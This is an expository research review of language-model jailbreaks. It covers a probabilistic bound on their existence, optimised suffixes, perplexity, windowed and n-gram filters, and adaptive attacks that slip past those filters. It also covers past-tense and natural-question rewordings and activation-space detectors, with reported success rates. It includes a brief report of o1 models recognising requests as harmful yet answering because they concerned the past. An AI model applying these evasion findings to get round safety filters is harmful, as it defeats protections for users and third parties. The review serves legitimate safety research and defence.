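A model counts as jailbroken if its harmful answers have a combined probability of at least *p*. Since an attacker can ask repeatedly, even a small *p* is dangerous. Su and colleagues prove that the chance that a jailbreak exists is at least

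1 − γ × (1 − Φ(*a* + ε√(*n* − 1)))

Here *n* is the number of possible answers, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The number *a* rises with the number of harmful answers and falls as *p* rises. The value of γ depends on training. It is 1 if training leaves the model equally likely to have any distribution of answers, and large if training concentrates the model on very safe distributions.

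With 1,001 possible answers, 70 of them harmful, and *p* = 10%, their approximate formula gives *a* as about −3.3. If γ = 1, the lower bound on the chance of a jailbreak is about 0.05% when the attacker can't move the distribution at all, 46% when ε = 0.1 and 99.9% when ε = 0.2. If γ = 1,000, the bound is below zero in all three cases, so it guarantees nothing.

Jailbreaks are therefore unavoidable unless training concentrates the model strongly enough on safe answers. Su and colleagues doubt that it can, because there are so many ways to write a harmful answer and relatively few safe examples. But the theorem assumes that effective queries exist rather than deriving their existence from how models learn. It also sets no condition on how rare those queries are, so it is equally compatible with jailbreaks in strange text and in ordinary sentences.

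Su and colleagues propose changing the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. For harmful prompts, their version compares the new model with the starting model's response to the same prompt preceded by a safety instruction. Averaged over 11 kinds of test, this reduced the attack success rate from 42% to 37% on one set of requests and from 28% to 21% on another. The old penalty contributed to the problem, but most of the attacks that worked before still worked.

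### Did the model learn a rule or a pattern?

The essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* treats these failures as evidence of inner misalignment, in which a model learns an objective other than the one its training was meant to teach. It argues that the rule against helping people cause serious harm is simple and very common in both pretraining text and safety training, and that companies have strong reasons to make models follow it. If translating or encoding a request still gets around the rule, the essay concludes, the model must have learned narrow patterns that match the rule only on the training distribution.

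A commenter below the essay makes the best reply, which is that a model can have learned the rule and still be deceived. Some jailbreaks describe false circumstances in which helping would be right. Such a story should work only on a model that takes moral reasons into account, so its success is evidence that the model is gullible, not that it has a different objective.

This reply is convincing for invented stories, but it doesn't cover Base64 or Zulu, where the request keeps its meaning and contains no lie. For languages, the results of Aziz and colleagues offer a better answer. If a model's internal measure of harm carries over to Khmer and only its strength is wrong, the model has learned something broader than a pattern in English text, but not a rule that reliably controls what it does.

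The smaller language gap in recent models doesn't settle the question either. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) argues that developers mostly patch particular attacks and leave similar ones working, and enough patches could look like a general rule on any public test. A fairer test would use a kind of request that the model can understand but its safety training never included. Outside researchers can't be sure they have found one without seeing the training prompts.

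## Jailbreaks made of improbable text, and filters that look for it

Optimised suffixes are the jailbreaks most likely to work by leaving the training data, if any do. An automated search finds them by keeping whatever text makes a compliant answer more probable. The search does not select for readability, and most possible sequences of tokens are unreadable, so the suffixes it finds usually are too.

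Such suffixes worked well on some open models. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, measured attack success rates of 96% on Guanaco and 79% on Vicuna, the two models used in the search. The same suffixes succeeded 70% of the time on Falcon, which was not used in the search, but only 12% on MPT and 4% on ChatGLM.

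Jailbreaks made of improbable text transfer poorly to the stronger closed models that researchers have tested more recently. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) covers a related attack, prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. Strings optimised on the small model Qwen3-4B still worked 22–30% of the time on much larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in between, at up to 7.7%. Much of what these strings exploit therefore seems peculiar to one family of models, much like Nakkiran's adversarial images, which fooled one network and almost no others.

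### How perplexity works

Filters for improbable text usually use perplexity as their score. For a text of *t* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) × Σ ln P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, ..., *x*ᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. This is the same as multiplying the probabilities together, taking the *t*-th root and dividing 1 by the result. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities to the same four words in two different orders, with each word counting as one token.

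| Text | Probability of each word in turn | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| the kettle is warm | 0.05, 0.002, 0.25, 0.04 | 10⁻⁶ | 32 |
| warm the is kettle | 0.0002, 0.02, 0.0001, 0.00025 | 10⁻¹³ | 1,778 |

A perplexity of 32 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. The second order has a much higher perplexity because almost every word is unlikely given the words before it.

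Because perplexity is an average, one odd word can raise it a lot in a short text. If we replaced "kettle" in the first sentence with an obscure surname 10,000 times less probable, and the other probabilities stayed the same, the perplexity would rise tenfold. In a text of 40 tokens, the same change would raise it by about 26%.

### Filters for whole prompts

The simplest filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above some threshold. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tested this with GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They generated about 1,400 prompts with the suffix search that Andy Zou and colleagues published that year, and collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those that could count as real attacks were above 200.

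The exceptions ended in a row of exclamation marks, the placeholder that the search starts with. They had no effect as attacks, and their perplexity was below 18 because after a few exclamation marks, another is easy to predict. Like an image of a single colour, a text can be highly probable and still be nothing like what people normally produce.

False alarms were the larger problem. Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones with computer code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. Prompts with suffixes are fairly long, since the suffix is added to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. On new prompts, it caught 355 of the 359 real suffix attacks.

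The same classifier caught none of 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand. Their perplexities were similar to those of ordinary text, and length didn't help tell them apart.

A filter that measures the perplexity of the whole prompt can also miss a suffix in a long prompt. Suppose a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000 and the text before it has a perplexity of 30. If that text is a 15-token request, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 830. If it is 500 tokens of ordinary text, the perplexity is about 38, which is too low for any usable threshold to catch.

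### Filters for short windows

Jain and colleagues dealt with this dilution by splitting the prompt into stretches of ten tokens and scoring each separately. The filter flags the prompt if any stretch is too improbable. In the example above, a stretch entirely inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 10,000 however long the rest of the prompt is.

They set the threshold at the highest value of any stretch of text in a benchmark of plain harmful requests. All the plain requests therefore pass, and the filter catches a prompt only because of the added string. It caught every optimised suffix on all five models they tested. The version that scored the whole prompt did almost as well, because these prompts were short.

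The windowed filter also flagged 9% of ordinary instructions on average, compared with 6% for the whole-prompt version. The rate ranged from 2% to 16% depending on which model computed the probabilities. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a 9% rate means about 90 false alarms per attack. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a filter that rejects prompts outright, and suggested checking flagged prompts further instead.

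They also tried adaptive attacks that searched for suffixes that were both effective and probable. In 2023 the search couldn't achieve both. When it put enough weight on probability for about 20% of the suffixes to pass the windowed filter, the suffixes were hardly more effective than no suffix. Some shorter suffixes did better, but even those of the most successful length passed the filter only about a third of the time.

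Most image detectors had failed against adaptive attacks. Jain and colleagues thought the filter did better because text, which an attacker can change only by whole tokens, is much harder to search than images. They left open whether a better search method would defeat the filter. If it would, the filter worked in 2023 because searching was hard, not because jailbreaks have to be improbable.

### A filter that counts pairs

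Boreiko and colleagues (2024) ran the best test of this so far in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They wanted to compare attacks on equal terms. Perplexity from a language model is awkward for this because each model gives different values, and it is hard to say why a model assigns a low probability to a particular string.

They used a much older kind of language model, which only counts. It records how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text, and estimates the probability of a token from the one just before it:

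P(second token | first token) = number of times the pair occurs ÷ number of times the first token occurs

If "the" occurred a million times and "kettle" came next 50 times, the estimate would be 0.00005. A pair that never occurred would get a probability of zero by this formula, so these models normally give unseen pairs a tiny probability instead. The perplexity formula then works as before. To see why a string scored badly, you can look up which of its pairs are rare and where the common ones come from.

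Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.9% of normal text passes. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, such a filter would raise about one false alarm per attack, which is far more practical than 90.

Effective attacks used many pairs that are rare in or absent from real text. Some of the rare ones are typical of particular sources, such as Reddit posts or computer code. This fits quite well with the claim that suffixes exploit sparse regions. The filter also cut success rates to about zero for suffix attacks that hadn't been adapted to it.

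Then the researchers adapted the attacks so that the search only considered text the filter would accept. The strongest attack's average success rate across ten models fell from 89% to 82%. The adapted attacks also got past both kinds of filter from 2023.

So the restriction that had stopped almost all unadapted attacks eliminated only about one in thirteen of an adapted attacker's successes. If these jailbreaks had depended on pairs too rare for the filter to accept, removing those pairs should have stopped most of them. The search had apparently used improbable text because such text is plentiful and nothing discouraged its use. The success rate did fall, so improbable text made the attacks somewhat easier, but they didn't require it.

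Natural-sounding text was not an advantage in itself. Under the same rules, attacks that search directly over tokens did considerably better than attacks in which another language model writes the prompt, even though the model's prompts are usually more readable.

### How ordinary the adapted suffixes were

The adapted suffixes were still odd text, but they scored just under the threshold. A filter that only checks pairs can't do much about this, because a string can consist of common pairs and still mean nothing, as in "at the end of the same as a result of the other". A person would notice this immediately, and a language model that reads the whole string would detect it too.

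This result has two possible explanations. The suffixes may still be off the data manifold and the filter too crude to detect this, in which case a better measure of naturalness might stop them. Or the search may have made the suffixes only natural enough to pass the filter, and would have found more natural ones if the filter had been stricter. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the attacker had no reason to stay well below the filter's threshold.

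The results for different models give some support to the second interpretation. Successful attacks on Llama 3.1 used more natural pairs, so a suffix doesn't always need the rarest pairs to work. The properties that make a suffix work seem to depend partly on the model.

A defender could also lower the threshold, as Boreiko and colleagues did in a test on Llama 2. Any suffix that passes the stricter filter would also have passed the looser one, so this can only reduce the attacker's options. But it also raises more false alarms, ten times as many if the filter passes 99% of normal text instead of 99.9%.

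Even at the looser threshold, the filter rejected 68.7% of prompts translated into Finnish and 29% of those translated into German. Presumably the trillion tokens contain far less Finnish than English, so correct Finnish looks like a string of rare pairs. The "99.9% of normal text" figure was true of the text used to set the threshold, but not of these translations.

The pair counts describe text in general, which is closer to pretraining data than to safety training data. An adapted suffix with fairly common pairs is still very unlike the prompts in safety training, so Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalisation could still explain why it works. The experiment is evidence against the claim that jailbreaks must be improbable as text, which is the assumption behind perplexity filters.

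### Suffixes that read more naturally

Some newer searches aim for readable suffixes from the start. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, for prompt injection against Gemini 1.5 models, a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but badly against one that produces readable text.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, made the test harder still. They collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five search methods, some of which aim for fluent text. They then picked 1,012 harmless prompts, many of them not in English, with perplexities matching those of the more fluent attacks, so that whole-prompt perplexity couldn't separate the two groups. They wanted to know whether the order of the tokens contains information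 that perplexity loses by averaging over them.

Their detector follows the model's uncertainty about the next token as it reads the prompt. The developer's standing instructions, which come before every user's message, provide a normal level of uncertainty and a normal amount of variation. The detector expresses each later value as a deviation *Z* from that level, and keeps a running total that can't go below zero:

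new total = max(0, old total + *Z*)

The filter raises an alarm when the running total, which can't fall below 0, passes a threshold. If the threshold is 4, deviations of 3, −2 and −2 give totals of 3, 1 and 0, so the one surprising word doesn't set off the alarm. Five deviations of 1 in a row give totals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which do set it off, even though each deviation is small.

The table gives each method's AUROC, where guessing would give 0.5.

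| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity | Best window | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Most of the improvement came from keeping a running total rather than from the choice of what to add up. On Llama 2 7B, a running total of how improbable each token was did slightly better than one based on uncertainty (0.92 against 0.88). A suffix can therefore have an unremarkable average perplexity and still contain a long run of slightly unusual tokens.

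This is the best evidence that fluent suffixes remain unusual in some way, but the detector is not yet a practical filter. On Llama 2 7B, at the threshold that best balanced missed attacks and false alarms, about one flagged prompt in five was harmless, even though half of the test prompts were attacks. That implies a false alarm rate of roughly 20% on harmless prompts that were deliberately difficult. Alshaalan and Rodrigues see the detector as a first stage that selects prompts for a slower safety classifier. In a separate test where about 4% of prompts were attacks, it reduced the classifier's work by 17–22% with no loss in accuracy.

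The suffixes in the test were also not designed to evade this detector, and the researchers warn that attackers may learn to keep the uncertainty steady. Similarly, the windowed filter of 2023 could not be tested properly until someone had a good enough search method.

Suffixes may also produce unusual activations inside the model. *Between the Bars*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that optimised jailbreaks are highly out-of-distribution for the model, even compared with baseline prompts of very similar meaning. Simple methods could separate the activations from the two kinds of prompt without labels. This is weak evidence for the location link, because two groups can be easy to separate even when both lie in well-populated regions, as English and French prompts presumably do. The finding also doesn't show whether the unusual activations make the model comply.

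### Attacks that a perplexity filter never flags

An attacker who writes in ordinary sentences doesn't need to adapt to a perplexity filter. In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy audited several defences in *Breaking the Assumptions*, using 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. The prompts were fluent and relied on techniques such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. The audit covered six open models and five thresholds for the perplexity detector, producing 3,000 records.

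No record had a perplexity score above the detector's threshold, and the jailbreak succeeded in 346 of them. A separate rule in the same defence, based on token ratios, filtered 803 records. According to Pratap and colleagues, the jailbreak prompts scored at or below the range of harmless text, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also reject most harmless prompts.

The figure of 3,000 makes the result look larger than it is, since there were only 100 different texts, each repeated 30 times. The zero is also partly due to how Pratap and colleagues define the jailbreaks they study, as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, which a perplexity filter could hardly be expected to catch. Alon and Kamfonas had already reported the same weakness in 2023. The audit's new finding is that such prompts circulate publicly and still work on some fairly recent models, even though no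 one designed them to get past the filter.

These jailbreaks work on some models much more than on others. Granite 4.1 accounts for 260 of the 346 successes and Phi-4 for 55, while OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 never complied. All six models received the same 100 texts, so how improbable the text was can't explain why one model answered and another refused.

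## Jailbreaks in ordinary language

Many fluent jailbreaks that pass perplexity filters are long and elaborate, with invented roles and scenarios, but others are short questions that anyone might type. The short questions are the strongest evidence against the claim that jailbreaks work by leaving the pretraining data, because that data contains many questions like them.

### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had a language model rewrite each one as a question about the past in 20 different versions. A harmless equivalent is asking how people baked bread instead of how to bake it. An attack succeeded if at least one version got a harmful answer. They repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The study, first released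 in July 2024, covers models from that year and slightly earlier. The table gives success rates for some of the models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Plain request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
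| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

R2D2's developers had trained it specifically to resist optimised suffixes, which did little to protect it from ordinary questions.

Allowing twenty attempts helps the attacker, but a single past-tense attempt worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. Repetition alone achieves much less. When Addepalli and colleagues sent GPT-4o each plain JailbreakBench request 100 times, only 3% of the requests ever got a harmful answer.

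Changing the tense did not work on some requests. If every request had the same 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, three attempts would have been enough for 92% of them, but 20 attempts reached only 88%. The attack worked less well on requests involving harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such requests contain telltale words that often trigger a refusal on their own.

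The size of the effect also depends on the judge. With Llama-3 70B, a stricter judge, the past-tense success rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the same judge, optimised suffixes, which are improbable text, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. These suffixes were developed on the older model Vicuna. The ordinary past-tense questions worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

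Rarity in pretraining is also a poor explanation for the difference between tenses, since questions about the past are presumably at least as common online as questions about the future. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety datasets may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may treat historical questions as less harmful.

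Only the first explanation involves a coverage gap. In the second, the model has learned from plenty of data that people who ask about history usually mean no harm, and it applies this too widely. The o1 models, which reason before they answer, provide some support for the second explanation. According to summaries of their reasoning, the models identified requests as potentially harmful but often answered anyway because the requests were about the past. These summaries may not show what caused the answers.

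### What past-tense refusals fixed

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in ordinary conversations to keep the model from refusing everything. The number of conversations ranged from about 900, which made refusals 30% of the data, to about 19,000, which made refusals 2%. They measured false refusals on 100 borderline but harmless requests about similar topics.

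| Share of refusals in the new data | Past-tense attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples almost completely stopped the attack, even for requests that weren't in the new data. But the versions of the model that stopped it also refused at least a fifth of the harmless requests. The harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense, so the test doesn't show how the model treats ordinary history questions. The attack success rate doesn't show this either, since it would be 0% for a model that refused every question about the past.

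"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" concludes that models are vulnerable to past-tense requests mainly because these are out-of-distribution relative to the refusal examples. Its experiment shows that training on past-tense refusals can remove the weakness, but it is less informative about the cause, because the same training would also correct a model that had learned to trust historical questions too much. A useful control would be to add the same number of new present-tense refusals instead. If those made past-tense attacks fail just as often, the missing tense could not have been the main problem.

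### Natural questions related to a refused one

Someone who changes the tense of a harmful request is still trying to get around a refusal. Addepalli and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether models also fail on questions that nobody designed as attacks. In their map of nested regions, these questions fall within pretraining text. For each JailbreakBench request, they collected about 1,000 related questions of this kind and used them to test models from 2023 and 2024.

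At least one related question got a harmful answer from GPT-4 for 82% of the requests, and from GPT-3.5 for 93%. Simple paraphrases of the requests succeeded for 41% with GPT-4 and 66% with GPT-3.5. A question counted as a success only if it got a harmful answer at least three times out of four.

The successful questions were also close to ordinary text in probability. Addepalli and colleagues used the model Gemma 2 to find the least probable five-word stretch in each prompt. Its log probability averaged −48 for the plain requests, −55 for the natural questions and −145 for prompts with optimised suffixes. The natural questions would therefore be far harder to catch than the suffixes with a filter that scores short stretches of text.

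They then tested defences that rely on attacks containing strange words or failing after small changes. The table gives success rates on GPT-3.5.

| Type of attack | No defence | Unknown words removed | Words replaced by synonyms | Random changes to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural questions | 95% | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| Fluent prompts refined by another model | 71% | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| Optimised suffixes | 47% | 9% | 15% | 0% |

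The fluent prompts in the second row also read as proper sentences, but most of them stopped working after small changes. Fluency alone therefore doesn't explain why the natural questions kept working so well.

The headline rates are measured per request, not per question. In a separate test on GPT-4o, 89% of requests had at least one successful question, 68% had at least ten and 8% had at least 100. On average, GPT-4o safely handled all but about 36 of the 1,000 questions per request.

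Counting a request as broken after a single success also magnifies the effect of the automated judge's mistakes. The judge marked as harmful 10.5% of the examples that people had labelled safe. Its error rate on clear refusals is probably much lower, but even a rate of 0.2% would give about an 86% chance of at least one false success in 1,000 independent questions. The figure that requires at least ten successes is more reliable. The judge also compared each answer with the new question instead of the refused request, so some successes may be answers to milder questions.

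### Rewordings on newer models

The tense effect was still large in leading models at the end of 2025. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with 60 requests in English and Hausa, a West African language. Across both languages, the models gave harmful answers to 84.4% of past-tense requests, 60.0% of present-tense ones and 42.8% of future-tense ones. In English, with a single attempt at each request, GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers to 38% of present-tense requests and 83% of past-tense ones.

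These rates aren't comparable with those from 2024. The requests covered topics such as exam cheating and local kinds of fraud, and the models answered many of them even when asked directly. The experiment is better evidence that tense still matters than that current models will answer most dangerous requests.

Other rewordings have much smaller average effects. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (August 2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues tested 370 harmful requests on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the original wording with a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Paraphrasing raised the rate of harmful answers on GPT-4o from 5.4% to 7.0% but lowered it on the other four models. Only one of the 20 combinations of model and rewording showed a statistically significant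 increase.

Answers to individual requests changed more with wording than these averages did. Depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests got a safe answer in their original wording and a harmful one in at least one other wording. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times on two of the models, no safe answer became harmful, so randomness in the answers doesn't explain the changes. In a separate set of harmless prompts, rewording changed the response from an answer to a refusal for 6–18% of them.

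Rewording a request can turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal. The results look more like an irregular boundary between refusing and answering than a protected area around the request's standard wording. If safety training protected only that area, moving away from the standard wording should usually make harmful answers more common.

Ordinary language also works better than strange formats on some of the strongest models of 2026. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Single attempts at persuasion in ordinary language succeeded 3.00% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Claude Fable 5, compared with 0.17% and 0.04% for encodings, ciphers and fixed templates. Many of these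 older methods have been public for years, so developers have had time to train against them.

The newer Claude Fable 5.1 did worse against persuasion, at 7.63%. Franco used a newer model to write the prompts for that test, which may explain part of the increase. Persuasion also adds reasons to comply instead of only rewording the request, so it may work through competing objectives.

A model can refuse less often without giving many more harmful answers. In November 2026, *Which Words a Model Fears* reported that replacing particular words in harmful prompts lowered the refusal rates of five Qwen3.5 models by 8–20 percentage points but raised the share of harmful answers by at most 2.6 points. Counting every non-refusal as a successful jailbreak would greatly exaggerate the models' vulnerability to these replacements.

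### How far is outside the safety-training data?

Even ordinary questions could lie outside the safety-training data, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue about requests in the past tense. *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) similarly attributes successful attacks to shifts away from the local "safety regions" that alignment creates. This explanation is also a form of mismatched generalisation, and it may well be correct. But outside researchers can rarely see the safety-training data, so they may be tempted to infer its contents from what the model refuses.

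GPT-4o reliably refused the plain JailbreakBench requests, which Addepalli and colleagues take as a sign that its training data may have included them. GPT-3.5 answered 29% of the same requests, and they suggest that its training data did not include them all. These guesses are reasonable, but they can't also serve as evidence for the coverage explanation. If we infer from a refusal that the training data covered a prompt, and from a harmful answer that it didn't, no result could count against the explanation.

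A useful explanation of jailbreaks has to predict which prompts will fail. If every prompt that isn't an exact copy of a training example counts as outside the data, then almost everything users type is outside it, including the roughly 960 in 1,000 natural questions that GPT-4o handled safely.

The claim that jailbreaks succeed by leaving the training data is circular unless researchers choose a measure of distance and a cutoff before they look at the model's answers. They can then compare equally harmful requests on either side of the cutoff. If the claim is right, the model should fail more often on the requests farther from the training data.

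One way to measure how similar two texts are is to compare the vectors that a separate language model computes for them. Addepalli and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Among questions with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the refused request, the success rate on GPT-3.5 was still close to 80%. The rate fell as they raised this threshold.

That fall doesn't show that distance matters, because a stricter limit also leaves fewer questions to try. Suppose every question had a 1% chance of working, however similar it was to the original. With 1,000 questions, at least one would almost certainly work, but with 50 the chance would be only about 40%. A better test would compare the share of questions that work at each level of similarity.

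The average numbers of successes provide a rough version of this test, since the paraphrases were generally more similar to the refused requests than the natural questions were. On GPT-4o, about 22 in 1,000 paraphrases worked, compared with 36 natural questions, as the distance explanation predicts. On GPT-3.5, more paraphrases worked (264) than natural questions (123). However, GPT-3.5 also answered many of the plain requests, so similarity to a plain request is a poor guide to what its safety training covered.

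Another measure of distance could compare meaning. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), which studies false refusals, sorts rewordings into three levels. The first keeps all the entities, events and actions, the second may drop one of them, and the third may drop any number. By this measure, many past-tense rewordings would be very close to the original, and their high success rate would be evidence against the distance explanation.

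A measure based on grammar could give the opposite result. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026), which extends the past-tense finding to image generators, suggests that safety datasets consist overwhelmingly of present-tense instructions. If a model's safety-training data is public, researchers could count the tenses in it and check whether the model refuses less reliably when requests use the rarer ones. Past-tense requests can be close to the training data by one measure and far from it by another, so choosing the measure after seeing the results would make the explanation circular again.

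The most direct test is to control the safety-training examples. *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, May 2026) outlines such an experiment. It fine-tunes three open models on prompts selected from a collection of more than 80,000, then measures how refusal of 2,999 other prompts depends on their distance from the fine-tuning examples. The researcher knows exactly which examples the fine-tuning added, but the developers had already trained the models on other data.

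Wang measures distance with each model's own vectors, which may already reflect whether the model classifies a prompt as harmful. If the prompts a model refuses lie close together partly because it refuses them, the distance partly reflects the refusals it is supposed to predict. Computing the distances before fine-tuning, and repeating the test with vectors from an unrelated model, would help show whether distance predicts refusal independently.

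## Where jailbreaks land inside the model, and detectors that measure distance there

A question in plain English can still produce unusual activations, so the claim that jailbreaks leave the training data could be true of activations even if it is false of text. Some researchers describe jailbreaks as moving the activations of harmful requests in among those of harmless prompts, where data are plentiful. Others find jailbreak activations in a region that neither harmless nor plainly harmful prompts reach. A detector of unusual activations would flag only the jailbreaks in such an empty region.

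### The refusal direction

Many of these studies measure a prompt's position along the refusal direction. For each layer *l* of the model, it is

*r*ₗ = average activation of harmful prompts − average activation of harmless prompts

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) summarises earlier research on the refusal vector in 13 open chat models. Adding this vector to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless prompts, and removing their component along it makes the model answer harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues constructed their harmfulness score for rare languages in the same way.

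Researchers usually report a prompt's alignment with the refusal direction as a cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine is a single number, while the activation vector of a typical 7-billion-parameter model has 4,096, so two prompts with the same alignment can have activations that are far apart in other directions.

### Among harmless prompts or outside both groups

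Gao and colleagues mapped the activations that 32,507 prompts produced in Vicuna 7B, an open chat model from 2023. The prompts were harmless instructions, harmful requests that failed to get a harmful answer, and successful jailbreaks from seven attack methods. They used multidimensional scaling, which places points on a plane so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible.

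In their results, jailbreaks formed distinct regions that overlapped little with plainly harmful requests. The jailbreaks came closest to harmless prompts in the middle layers and partly overlapped the harmful requests again in the deep layers. These findings are more mixed than their caption about jailbreaks entering "the benign space" suggests.

Gao and colleagues blame earlier disagreements on small samples. When they repeated one earlier analysis with its original 100 prompts of each type, most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side of a straight boundary. With 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts, about half fell on the harmful side. In another study's setup, jailbreaks sat close to harmless prompts with 60 prompts of each type, but separated from both groups with 500.

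Gao and colleagues conclude from a two-dimensional projection that no straight boundary separates harmless from harmful prompts in most layers. But groups that overlap in two dimensions can be separate in the full space, which has thousands. Aziz and colleagues could tell harmful and harmless prompts apart quite well with a single direction, although in different models.

Gao and colleagues also built a defence based on their findings. At a few layers, it pulls extreme activation values back towards an average computed from harmful requests and barely changes values already close to that average. The table shows how often Vicuna 7B withstood each kind of attack.

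| Attack text | Withstood without the defence | Withstood with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 4% | 100% |
| Readable prompt found by automated search | 6% | 44% |
| Prompt refined by another language model | 30% | 76% |
| Fixed template | 10% | 58% |

The average quality of the model's ordinary answers hardly changed (3.28 before and 3.33 after, on a 1 to 5 scale). The defence worked best on optimised suffixes, as we would expect if these suffixes stray furthest from normal activations. However, Gao and colleagues tuned the defence on suffix attacks, which could also explain the difference. The result doesn't settle where jailbreaks land, because pulling one towards harmful requests should restore refusal wherever it started.

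Derya and Sunar give the clearest evidence that jailbreak prompts can land outside both the harmless and harmful groups. In Llama 3 8B, they measured alignment with the refusal direction for harmless prompts, harmful requests and requests with optimised suffixes. At layer 18 of 32, harmless prompts had mildly positive values and harmful requests had clearly negative ones. (By the definition above, harmful prompts should have the higher values, so Derya and Sunar probably subtracted the averages the other way round.) Requests with suffixes had values close to zero, where there were few harmless prompts or ordinary harmful requests.

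The researchers found these suffixes with their own search, which worked on the activations at that layer and could stop once the model no longer refused. A search that starts from a harmful request and stops at the first success will tend to end partway between the two groups. The gap may therefore be typical of this attack rather than of jailbreaks in general.

Zhang and colleagues, whose detector compares a prompt with its nearest neighbours, describe a third pattern. The table puts the three side by side.

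| Study | Jailbreaks | Middle layers | Deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Seven methods | Closest to harmless prompts | Partly overlap harmful requests |
| Derya and Sunar | Their own optimised suffixes | Between the two groups | Move towards harmful requests |
| Zhang and colleagues | Readable prompts found by search | Closer to harmful requests | Move towards harmless prompts |

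The studies give accounts of the deep layers that are hard to reconcile, but they used different attacks and measured different things. Two measures can give different results even for the same prompt. A jailbreak might have the same refusal alignment as a harmful request and still have mostly harmless neighbours, because topic, length and format also affect the distance between activations. Where jailbreaks land therefore depends on the layer, the measure and the attack.

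### A shared direction that doesn't predict success

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a common change in activations across 26 types of jailbreak. If all jailbreaks shared one, the choice of attack would matter less. For each type that worked, they took the activation for a request in its jailbreak form, subtracted the activation for the same request in plain form, and averaged the differences over 282 pairs. They call this average a jailbreak vector.

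In four models that are easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different types of jailbreak had an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66. A vector for happiness and one for translation into Italian (which failed as an attack) were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors, so the jailbreak vectors aren't similar just because all activations in a model tend to point in similar directions.

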